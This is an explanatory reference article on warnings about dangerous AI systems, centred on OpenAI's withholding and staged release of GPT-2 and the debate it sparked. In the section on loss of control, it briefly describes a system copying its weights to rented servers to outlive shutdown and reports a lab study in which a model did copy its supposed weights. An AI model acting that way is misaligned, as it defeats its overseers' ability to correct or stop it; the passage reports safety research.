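# Warnings that specific AI systems were too dangerous, from GPT-2 to the 2023 pause letter

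## The warnings and the questions to ask of them

Between 2019 and 2023, developers, campaigners, politicians and academic critics argued that the public should not have certain AI systems, or that nobody should yet build stronger ones. An early case was GPT-2, a text-generating program that the American developer OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first kept largely to itself. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, went further and asked every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful models for at least six months. People still dispute whether these warnings were right. Some critics argue that the earlier warnings proved false, so later warnings from the same people deserve less belief. This reference calls that argument the crying-wolf charge.

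The charge has gained weight because a developer has again restricted access to a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, saying it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compared this with OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 seven years earlier. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all put their names to the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic.

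### Language models, weights and compute

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). A good guess at the next word often depends on grammar, facts or the direction of an argument. GPT-2 could translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree without being trained for those tasks, although specialised systems did them better.

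The program contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the model guesses wrongly during training, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the next guess better. The model also learns some numbers that shift each unit's output in the same way. Together, the weights and these other numbers are the model's parameters, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them. In debates about release, "model weights" usually means all the parameters, as it does here.

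Engineers don't write these numbers by hand, and developers can't tell from them what the model will be able to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, notes that new abilities are often hard to predict even for the people who build the models. The warnings were so uncertain partly because the people giving them were guessing at abilities as well as consequences.

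Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and the count says nothing about how fast the computers ran. For language models of the usual design, a rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text,

where a unit is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion units of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and doubling both quantities quadruples the bill.

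People often treat this number as a rough measure of a model's power. The Future of Life Institute did so when it explained its letter, and that was reasonable in 2023. The measure has since become less accurate. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after the main training run and from letting them compute for longer before they answer. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on much of the ability at a fraction of the cost. A limit on FLOP may therefore apply to different models than a limit on ability.

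A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so the term also needs a date. GPT-2 set records on several language benchmarks in 2019 but would set none today.

### Open weights and access through an interface

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of processor time at February 2024 rental prices. But copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

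A developer can keep a model in-house, offer it through a website or an app, or offer it through a programming interface (an API), which lets other companies' software send requests to it. In each case the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch the traffic, block a customer, tighten a filter or switch the model off. A developer that releases open weights, which anyone may download, loses those powers. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but nobody can recall the ones already on other people's machines, and users can retrain a model until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

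The same freedom has benefits that critics of open release sometimes overlook. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and outside researchers can examine the model's inner workings. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are safe, because users find ways around their safeguards too.

A cautious developer can withhold a finished model, either by not releasing it or by giving it only to selected users. It can also use a staged release, publishing a family of models from smallest to largest and reviewing the effects after each step.

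### The warnings by date

| Date | System | Who warned | What they asked for or did | Harm they named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI, its developer | Withheld the full model; asked for debate on what laboratories should publish | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing |
| June 2022 | GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the forum 4chan | AI researchers | An end to its free distribution | Hateful and harassing text |
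| 2022 | Image generators | Developers of some of the models; a member of the US Congress | Restricted access; government controls on unsafe releases | Violent and sexual images, faked pictures of real people |
| November 2022 | Galactica, Meta's model for scientific text | Scientists and AI researchers | Withdrawal of the public demonstration | False science in an authoritative style |
| From March 2023 | Llama, Meta's language models | US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal; biosecurity researchers | An account of how Meta had weighed the risks; tighter control of weights | Fraud, malicious software, help with biological weapons |
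| 22 March 2023 | Models more powerful than GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | A pause in training of at least six months | Propaganda, loss of jobs, loss of control of civilisation |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT | Italy's data protection authority | A halt to the processing of Italian users' data | Unlawful use of personal data, false statements about people, exposure of children |
| 2023 onward | Voice and video generators | Researchers, consumer-protection officials, some developers | Restricted access, proof of consent, labelling | Fraud by impersonation, political deception |

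"Warning" here covers several kinds of action. OpenAI restricted its own product, somewhat to its own disadvantage. The Italian authority issued a legally binding order. The critics of Galactica could only publicize their objections. The pause letter also differs from the others because its demand concerned models stronger than any then on the market, while most of the others concerned models that were already built or in public use.

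### Misuse, loss of control and existential risk

Misuse risk is the risk that people use a working system to do harm. Kapoor and colleagues cite a case that predates every image generator in the table, in which people used a bot on the messaging service Telegram to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot correct or stop it. For example, a system might copy its own weights to rented servers before its operators shut it down, and keep running there. Bengio and colleagues say this would require a system that is able to undermine control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server, but models in other tests could not reliably get past the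 identity checks involved in renting computers. The evidence in Bengio and colleagues' report ends in December 2025, so its judgement that systems could not yet cause such a loss of control applies to the models of that time.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The term describes how bad an outcome is, whatever its cause. One example would be a system beyond anyone's control wiping out humanity, but misuse could in principle do the same through an engineered disease. Most imaginable losses of control would be far less severe. Experts are sharply divided between those who find extinction through AI plausible and those who expect that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

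Two entries in the table fit none of these headings well. Critics complained that Galactica was unreliable, and the Italian order was largely about privacy law.

### Five questions

The same questions serve for every case:

1. What exactly did the people giving the warning claim?
2. What kind of harm did they mean?
3. What threshold or condition did the claim imply?
4. Did events meet that condition, and when?
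5. What harm followed, and what would have followed otherwise?

It is easy to judge a warning without asking these questions, even though they look obvious. For example, a reader may not check what the warning claimed. The Decoder states that OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". OpenAI did not use that phrase in its announcement, where it cited concerns about malicious uses and called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment. A reader who relies on the paraphrase will fault OpenAI for a confident prediction it did not make. If some disaster had followed, the same reader would have given OpenAI too much credit.

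Confusing one kind of harm with another can wrongly discredit a warning or wrongly support one. OpenAI was worried that GPT-2 would be used for spam and fake news, so humanity's survival after its release does not refute the warning. A flood of faked nude pictures supports warnings about the misuse of image generators, but not a forecast of runaway machines. Broad labels cause confusion even within misuse. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers who write about "cybersecurity risk" often lump together threats that need separate analysis, such as finding flaws in software and writing malicious code. The pause letter lists propaganda and unemployment alongside loss of control, and a fair reader has to judge each of them separately.

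An implied threshold is the level of capability or scale at which, on a literal reading of a warning, danger begins or work should stop. The Future of Life Institute set its threshold above GPT-4, and *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. Years of ordinary use of GPT-4 are therefore not evidence against the letter. Other warnings have no clear threshold, which is a fault in them, but neither side is entitled to supply a convenient one afterwards. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to tell at what point a model would be likely enough to undermine control that compulsory measures would be justified.

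The dates of a warning and of the evidence about it matter because models change faster than people's opinions of them. On biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues could cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information an attacker would need. During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is weaker than a demonstration of uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with their existing tools. Still, the two findings concern different generations of models, and a conclusion from 2024 does not carry over to 2026. A conditional warning without a date can look false before its condition is met, and its defenders can still say it is too early to judge long after the condition has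 passed.

The last question is the hardest because half of it concerns events that did not happen. Its central idea is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what was already possible through search engines, older tools or rival models. To estimate it, Kapoor and colleagues propose identifying the threat and who would carry it out, establishing the existing risk and defences, looking for evidence of added risk, asking how easily new defences could counter that risk, and stating the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against this scheme and found the analysis incomplete in six, but they stress that this does not make those studies wrong.

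Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors gave preliminary answers that differ by case. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders use the same tools. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images, because a user can adapt an open model to depict a particular person and pass the result to people with no technical skill. Several of the co-authors worked at organisations that release open models, including Meta and EleutherAI. Bengio advised the Future of Life Institute on the wording of the pause letter. Both works therefore come from people involved in the debate, and the two groups overlap, since Kapoor and Bommasani also belonged to the writing group of Bengio's report.

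A warning can look better or worse than it was if we ignore what would have happened otherwise. Counting every fake article written with a model as harm from its release makes the warning look prescient, even where the forger would have used another tool. A warning can also look foolish because the precaution worked and nothing bad happened. In the case of GPT-2, MIT Technology Review reported that Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, had recreated the model and made his version open. It also reported his view that withholding the original did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying. If a recent graduate could rebuild GPT-2, there was a limit to how much harm OpenAI could have prevented by withholding the full model or added by eventually releasing it.

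The choice of baseline also needs care. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially, even if each adds only an acceptable amount to the one before. A model may seem harmless compared with last year's competitors but not compared with what the public had in 2019.

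## What OpenAI said when it withheld GPT-2

OpenAI published its announcement on 14 February 2019 under the names of Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. Much of it describes what the 1.5-billion-parameter model could do. OpenAI said it would release a technical paper, code for generating text and a smaller version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

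The reason it gave was that people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It named four malicious uses:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of other people online
- automated abusive or faked posts on social media
- automated spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money

People were already doing all of these things by hand, so the argument was about cost. OpenAI considered GPT-2 together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video and concluded that fake content and disinformation campaigns were getting cheaper. It gave little evidence for the particular misuses, but it mentioned that it could retrain GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and then have the model write new ones for a given star rating and product category, which comes close to a demonstration of fake reviewing. Five years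 later, in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2024) conceded that OpenAI had run no experiment to support its claim about impersonation, although it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones.

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones.

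OpenAI's announcement warned about misuse. Every danger in it involves someone using the technology to deceive or harass other people, and it doesn't mention human extinction or loss of control. Even where OpenAI wrote of capabilities that nobody had yet anticipated, it meant new capabilities for "malicious actors", some of them political, who were already using fake accounts to drown out other people. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that OpenAI in 2025 linked its caution over GPT-2 to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap, but that Brundage denied that any of the caution rested on that belief.

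### The hedges and the implied condition

OpenAI called both the decision and its public discussion of it an experiment, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It was more confident that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, a question debated for years in biotechnology and computer security. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model and release their own copy, and hoped only to limit how many organisations would do so at first, giving the field more time for discussion.

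In the announcement, OpenAI gave no capability threshold, such as a test score or model size, at which a text generator becomes dangerous, and named no result that would clear the full model for release. It implied that people should have time to discuss such systems and prepare for them before anyone could download one at full strength. OpenAI promised to discuss the subject publicly again in six months. It also asked governments to monitor the spread and social effects of AI and to measure the progress of its capabilities.

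Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, came closest to giving a date. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), he said the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, and "I'd give it one or two years". That points to 2020 or 2021 and systems better than the one OpenAI was withholding. Later evidence can separately test the claims that people would misuse such models in the four ways listed and that a delay would help others prepare.

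### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

OpenAI had sent its material to selected journalists under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so several articles came out together on 14 February. The Guardian published Hern's *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release* (2019), under a headline that ended with "say creators". A day later, the Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), whose headline omitted "may". Cockburn's opening sentence also attributed the judgement to the creators, but the OpenAI statements he quoted further down were less definite.

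Wired's headline called the model "Too Dangerous to Make Public". Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator*, a note on a site for software developers, described that wording at the time as Wired's interpretation of what OpenAI had said. MIT Technology Review, which had also tried the model before publication, left the word "dangerous" out of its headline and named the risk of mass-produced fake news instead. By November, when OpenAI released the full model after reporting "no strong evidence of misuse", a headline from The Verge had attributed the description to OpenAI itself. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous* repeated that attribution.

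The phrase does not appear in the announcement, in the remarks that MIT Technology Review quoted from Clark, or in what David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, told Wired. Luan said only that someone with malicious intent might be able to generate high-quality fake news (Robitzski, 2019, *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous*). Somebody at OpenAI may have said it to a reporter in conversation, but the published record suggests that headline writers coined it, and the embargo makes it hard to tell which of them wrote it first.

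The Guardian's "may be" fairly summarized the position of OpenAI, which withheld the model over fears of misuse while doubting its own decision. The Independent's headline was not a fair summary, because it presented that doubt as a finding. OpenAI said on the record that it had not meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It said it was just not completely sure the model was safe, and was more worried about text generators in general. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* reported this denial but still gave OpenAI part of the blame. Half of the email to journalists was about one particular system and half was about the ethics of releasing any AI system, and reporters predictably merged the two.

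### The dispute of that month

Some observers welcomed the caution. Others accused OpenAI of fear-mongering or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI", according to a summary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an essay on each side. Hugh Zhang, one of its editors, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered him in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019).

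Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that people can easily create fake news without AI. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, joked on Twitter that every new human might spread fake news too, and asked whether we should stop making babies. This is an early form of the argument from marginal risk. Zelikman replied with the example of astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. Someone had flooded the US telecommunications regulator with bogus comments against net neutrality, which were detected because their format was nearly identical. Paying people to write varied comments is slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could produce any number of short, different comments on demand. The reply is plausible, but Zelikman had no measurements of how well such comments would work.

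Many specialists in language processing thought GPT-2 was nothing special, pointing out that it was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier. Zelikman accepted the point about size but cited GPT-2's test results in reply. The usual measure is perplexity, which is how unsure a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means it is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test that requires the model to keep track of a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6, where the previous record was 99 and humans score between 1 and 2. On a set of Wikipedia articles the gain was much smaller, from 18.3 to 17.48, although the earlier record-holder had trained specifically on those articles and GPT-2 had not.

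Zhang was less impressed by the writing itself. In OpenAI's showpiece, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals are named after their single horn but later described as having four. He thought none of the published samples were good enough for a malicious user to use directly. He had also complained that the unselected samples were much worse than the selected ones. Radford told him that he had linked to the wrong page, and Zhang added a correction saying that the two sets were much closer in quality than he had thought.

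In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Ryan Lowe of McGill University set out the theory that OpenAI withheld the model for publicity, knowing that reporters like stories about dangerous AI. The language researcher Matt Gardner added that journalists had seen the large model in advance, while no researcher he knew of had. Clark replied on Twitter that OpenAI wanted a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it. The embargo shows that OpenAI sought press coverage, and the announcement ends with a recruitment notice. But an organisation that sincerely wanted a public debate would also have sought coverage, so this doesn't establish OpenAI's motive. A desire for attention also wouldn't make the four misuses any less likely.

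**Withholding would hold back the wrong people.** Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the most careful case for release. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he estimated the price of a copy. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed 80 processors for a month. At the rental prices of the time, ten servers with eight processors each would cost

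$7.34 per hour × 720 hours × 10 servers ≈ $53,000.

He rounded this to $50,000 and doubled it to allow for mistakes. Someone more patient could buy eight processors and finish in ten months for about $20,000.

A foreign government that wanted to swing an election could easily afford $100,000, but small organisations could not. Howard believed that the only practical defence against machine-made disinformation was to give the same tools to the people it targeted. By his reasoning, OpenAI was keeping GPT-2 from the defenders while barely hindering the most serious attackers.

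Howard gave much of the reply himself, pointing to software security, where researchers who find a flaw normally help others prepare before they publish the details. He did not want zero-days, flaws that attackers can exploit before anyone has had that chance, to become normal in AI research. He expected withholding the model to give people at least a couple of months to prepare. On whether OpenAI should release it, he concluded, "Frankly, I don't know."

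Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, also argued for waiting because releasing the full model would be "irreversible". The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), a repost of an article from The Verge, reported his remark. It also included a precedent from Clark, in which programmers openly released face-swapping software and people soon used it to make pornography of others without their consent. Zelikman agreed with Howard that large corporations and governments could build their own GPT-2, and he expected a copy to appear online within months. He still thought the delay worthwhile because lawmakers could use the time.

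Zhang argued that openness was the better defence. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about the bomb doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but a public that knows about Photoshop is hard to fool with a doctored photograph, and he expected people to grow sceptical of machine-written text in the same way. Zelikman objected that people mostly use pictures to support a claim, whereas they use language to make the claim itself. He also saw drawbacks in the ways a sceptical public might adapt. Websites could verify that every user is a person, but this would reduce anonymity. Readers could trust only people they know, but this would enclose them in echo chambers. The public awareness Zhang described also doesn't require releasing the full weights, because people can learn from a paper and some samples that convincing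 fake text exists.

VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* noted that other researchers could not fully verify or replicate OpenAI's results because it kept the full model. Zhang conceded that nobody would doubt this result, given OpenAI's reputation, but he feared that less reliable laboratories would follow its example and that the field would lose its habit of sharing. OpenAI did release a smaller model and a paper, but these only partly met the complaint because the disputed abilities belonged to the large model. Zelikman suggested giving the full version to non-profit institutions under contract, for defined research purposes.

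**OpenAI gave no date for a full release.** It had called its approach "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thought the comparison did not fit. The EFF argued that disclosure in security means making the knowledge public within a reasonable time, after the maker of the faulty product has had a chance to fix it. Fake news has no such maker, and OpenAI had offered no plan for a final release. Zhang, too, would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date. Zelikman replied that he would favour a fixed delay if he believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time, but he did not believe they would.

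The EFF was right about the February text, in which OpenAI promised a discussion after six months but not a release. OpenAI introduced the idea of a staged release only in an update that May. It then published a version with 345 million parameters and began sharing the two larger ones, including the full model, with partners in AI and security research. It also released about 250,000 samples of output for each model and setting, so that outsiders could study how to detect machine-written text. It still set no date for releasing the full model.

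## What the staged release found and what came after GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. In a paper that VentureBeat quoted, it said larger versions tend to write coherent text more reliably, so it would use its findings from the smaller ones to decide about releasing the rest. It first listed the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later revised these counts slightly upward. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three largest models.

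| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | none published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

### What OpenAI weighed at each step

In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried more misuse risk than the smallest one but much less than the full one, and that many others could already train something comparable. It considered how easily various users could get coherent text from each size, and how much human work this took. It also considered when others were likely to publish a copy, what misuse it could observe, and what further misuse experts suspected. It weighed these factors against the demand for useful applications. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each factor, and it said it was unsure about some of them.

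By August, OpenAI had four research partners studying the full model. It said the early results on credibility made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models, but it published the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement. It planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the August model led it to reconsider. This was the closest OpenAI came to a stopping condition, but it set no numerical threshold for either the findings or the misuse.

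Other developers had released larger language models by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give the field one complete example of a staged release. It also pointed to the Cornell scores, which were 0.19 points higher for the full model than for the August one. OpenAI called this gain marginal and said it was therefore more inclined to release the full model.

That is a reasonable argument for the last step, but it depends on which earlier version the full model is compared with. The full model scored 0.84 points above the May version, a difference OpenAI called significant. The scores also don't measure the cost of producing fake text, which was the main concern of the February warning. Readers can find text from two models equally credible even if one model needs far more attempts to produce a usable page.

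### How the credibility tests worked

In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Newspapers picked up the 72% figure. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) describe the method in the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times story about North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protesting the American seizure of a cargo ship, and had it write the rest. About 500 people per model size, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then read one story each and said how credible it was.

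The researchers first rejected stories with grammatical mistakes, wrong job titles or sudden changes of subject, including one that began with Kim Jong Un and turned into a recipe for green Easter cake. They wanted to imitate a propagandist with decent English and some spare time. The 72% therefore measures a person and a program working together. Each fake story also opened with the first lines of the real newspaper article, which probably helped it.

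The groups were also small, with between 100 and 125 people reading each version of the story. Even if both groups in the main comparison had 125 members, sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 percentage points. The test supports the claim that GPT-2, with an editor, could produce a news story that most readers would accept, but not that it wrote about as well as the New York Times.

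In the same research, Kreps and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell machine-written stories from human ones, but that reading the machine-written stories did little to change their views on policy. Brundage worked at OpenAI, so the company was involved in this study, although the findings do not fully support either side of the February dispute.

However, a single story about a ship is a weak test of propaganda. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* pointed out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation around the 2016 American election, was trying to harden attitudes people already held. Another tactic is to produce so much noise that citizens stop listening. The experiment measured neither effect.

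### Detection and extremist propaganda

Software might recognise machine-written text even when people can't. For the November release, OpenAI trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. It caught about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model. In August, OpenAI had said that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

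The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy is larger than it looks, because people write most of the text online. Suppose that machines wrote 100 out of 10,000 posts and that a detector is right about 95% of each kind. It will catch 95 machine posts but also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote, so more than four in five of its flags will be wrong. At 99.9%, it would catch practically all of the machine posts and wrongly flag about ten others.

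OpenAI concluded that a detector of this quality would need to be combined with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as when and from where a text was posted. It expected the problem to get worse because larger models' output was harder to classify. Publishing the detector also let forgers practise evading it. But detectors became more accurate and more robust when trained on the output of larger models, which was one of OpenAI's arguments for releasing the full version of GPT-2.

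The most worrying of the partners' results came from the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Its researchers tested fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of texts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could write propaganda for each position. Automatic detection worked poorly on this output, although it could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. Because the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves, their work showed that an extremist group could do it but gave no evidence that any had.

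In November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and no instances of such use. It added that it "cannot be aware of all threats", that determined people could build a copy without waiting for a release, and that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

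The observation was also limited. Until November, OpenAI had released only the smaller models to the public, and the 774-million-parameter version had been out for less than three months. Seeing little misuse of those models over the summer was weak evidence about the full one.

### The copies

OpenAI had expected others to rebuild GPT-2, and they did so quickly. By August it had spoken with "more than five groups" that had replicated the model, though as far as OpenAI knew none had published a full-size version. OpenAI found these conversations awkward because the other groups' systems were proprietary and it was often unclear whom to approach. Also that August, the chip maker NVIDIA trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

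The full-size copy from Brown University came out after the August release, while OpenAI was still withholding its own. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to copy, and that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had now copied it. The team rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and approved. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They put the cost of computing at about $50,000, close to Howard's estimate in February.

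AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the episode as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That is fair, but the Brown students had help that nobody had in February. Google gave them computing time, and they adapted published code from Grover, a system that other researchers had revealed in May. Their copy shows only how easy replication was by late summer.

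Connor Leahy, a student, had tried to replicate GPT-2 earlier in the year, also on computers that Google lent him. He announced that he would publish his model on 1 July, but then decided against it. In his *Addendum* (2019), he admitted that the copy was much worse than he had believed. It had 1.5 billion parameters, but its perplexity on the LAMBADA test was 109, against 8.6 for GPT-2. That score was worse than the record GPT-2 had broken. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

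Leahy still withheld his model. He thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one, and that publishing it would undermine his message that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns. His failure to match GPT-2's performance also makes OpenAI's count of replications harder to interpret. A group can match a model's design and size and still produce something far weaker, and OpenAI did not publish test results for the groups it had spoken to.

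### Whether the delay bought anything

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models. The delay kept a model of that size out of public hands for about six months, until the Brown students published theirs.

The staged release produced real research, most of it before the full model came out, but it is hard to find a decision that the research changed. No finding stopped or postponed a release. Automatic detection, the defence OpenAI worked on hardest, still fell well short of OpenAI's own standard when the company released the full model. OpenAI could reply that it would have had the chance to stop if the results had been worse. That chance had some value in February, when nobody knew what the tests would show, but less by the autumn, because copies and larger models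 were appearing whatever OpenAI did.

The delay had a clearer effect on other developers. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the Grover team also staged their releases. The start-up AI21 Labs limited the public version of its text generator to the size that OpenAI and the Grover team had already released. OpenAI also published a template legal agreement for sharing unreleased systems with researchers and began work on publication rules with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body.

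Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues limited access to their model Grover for some months before releasing it to everyone. Grover could both write and detect fake news, and they argued that the best detector of machine-written news is a model that can write it. The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* reported that they first gave the largest version to more than 30 research teams that had applied, partly because of OpenAI's example. By the time of the full release, several other large models were public and the team saw "little harm" in adding theirs, an argument any developer could make once another had released a model.

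*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* favours staged release but argues that a neutral body should choose who gets early access, because auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2. They reported uncomfortable results, and there is no sign that they held back, but OpenAI still controlled which questions outsiders could study. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. The nine months of GPT-2's staged release were enough for surveys and detection tests, but too short to learn how people would misuse a model that most of them could not yet get.

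### The four misuses after 2019

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering its next large model, GPT-3, through an API, at first to a small group of approved users. The API let OpenAI see what customers asked for, which was impossible with GPT-2's open weights. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than it had planned for.

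That number is OpenAI's own count of the misuse it caught on its service. OpenAI did not break it down by type of misuse or say how many customers it had. The account dates from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT opened to the public, when the model was weaker and had far fewer users.

OpenAI had prepared most for **misleading news**. Past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which spread a misleading story or make it look popular, could be the greater risk. Its wording implies that some of the people it stopped were producing disinformation, but it did not describe any campaign or estimate how many readers one reached.

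Written **impersonation** is less well documented, and OpenAI's 2022 examples do not include it. Impersonation by cloned voice relies on a different technology.

For **abusive or faked posts**, OpenAI's clearest example was people using GPT-3 to role-play racist fantasies, a use it had not ranked highly in its first risk assessment. This confirms that users wanted abusive text and could get a language model to write it. But the February warning was about automated posting on social media, and generating abusive text does not by itself harass anyone. OpenAI did not say whether any of this material reached other people.

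Spam is the closest match to the misuse OpenAI warned about in 2019, though the company then gave it less attention than political disinformation. OpenAI found customers using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products, but it gave no example of phishing. By early 2022, the documented misuse covered spam, abusive text and apparently some disinformation, all with a model much larger than GPT-2.

OpenAI did not report how many people bought the medical products, or whether machine-written spam replaced spam that people would have written anyway. It acknowledged that individual outputs were hard to judge reliably and that their effect on society was even harder to measure. Its internal studies had "often raised more questions than answers". The Cornell experiments, which found little persuasive effect, remain the more direct evidence on persuasion from this period.

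Clark's estimate that propagandists could use the technology in one or two years was roughly right. GPT-3 arrived after sixteen months, and OpenAI was stopping misuse of it within two years of its release. The emphasis on propaganda was less accurate, because much of what people wanted was more ordinary. Looking back in 2024, Clark said that the severity of future harms is among the things that are hard to predict, and that justifying present policy with imagined risks is a big problem (quoted in Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*). He still stood by the GPT-2 announcement's request that governments monitor the technology more systematically.

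## Whether an uneventful release shows that a warning was wrong

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, and no disaster followed. People who say this proved the warning wrong may mean any of three things:

- GPT-2 was harmless.
- OpenAI overestimated the chance or the size of the harm, so its forecast was badly calibrated.
- Withholding the model was a bad decision.

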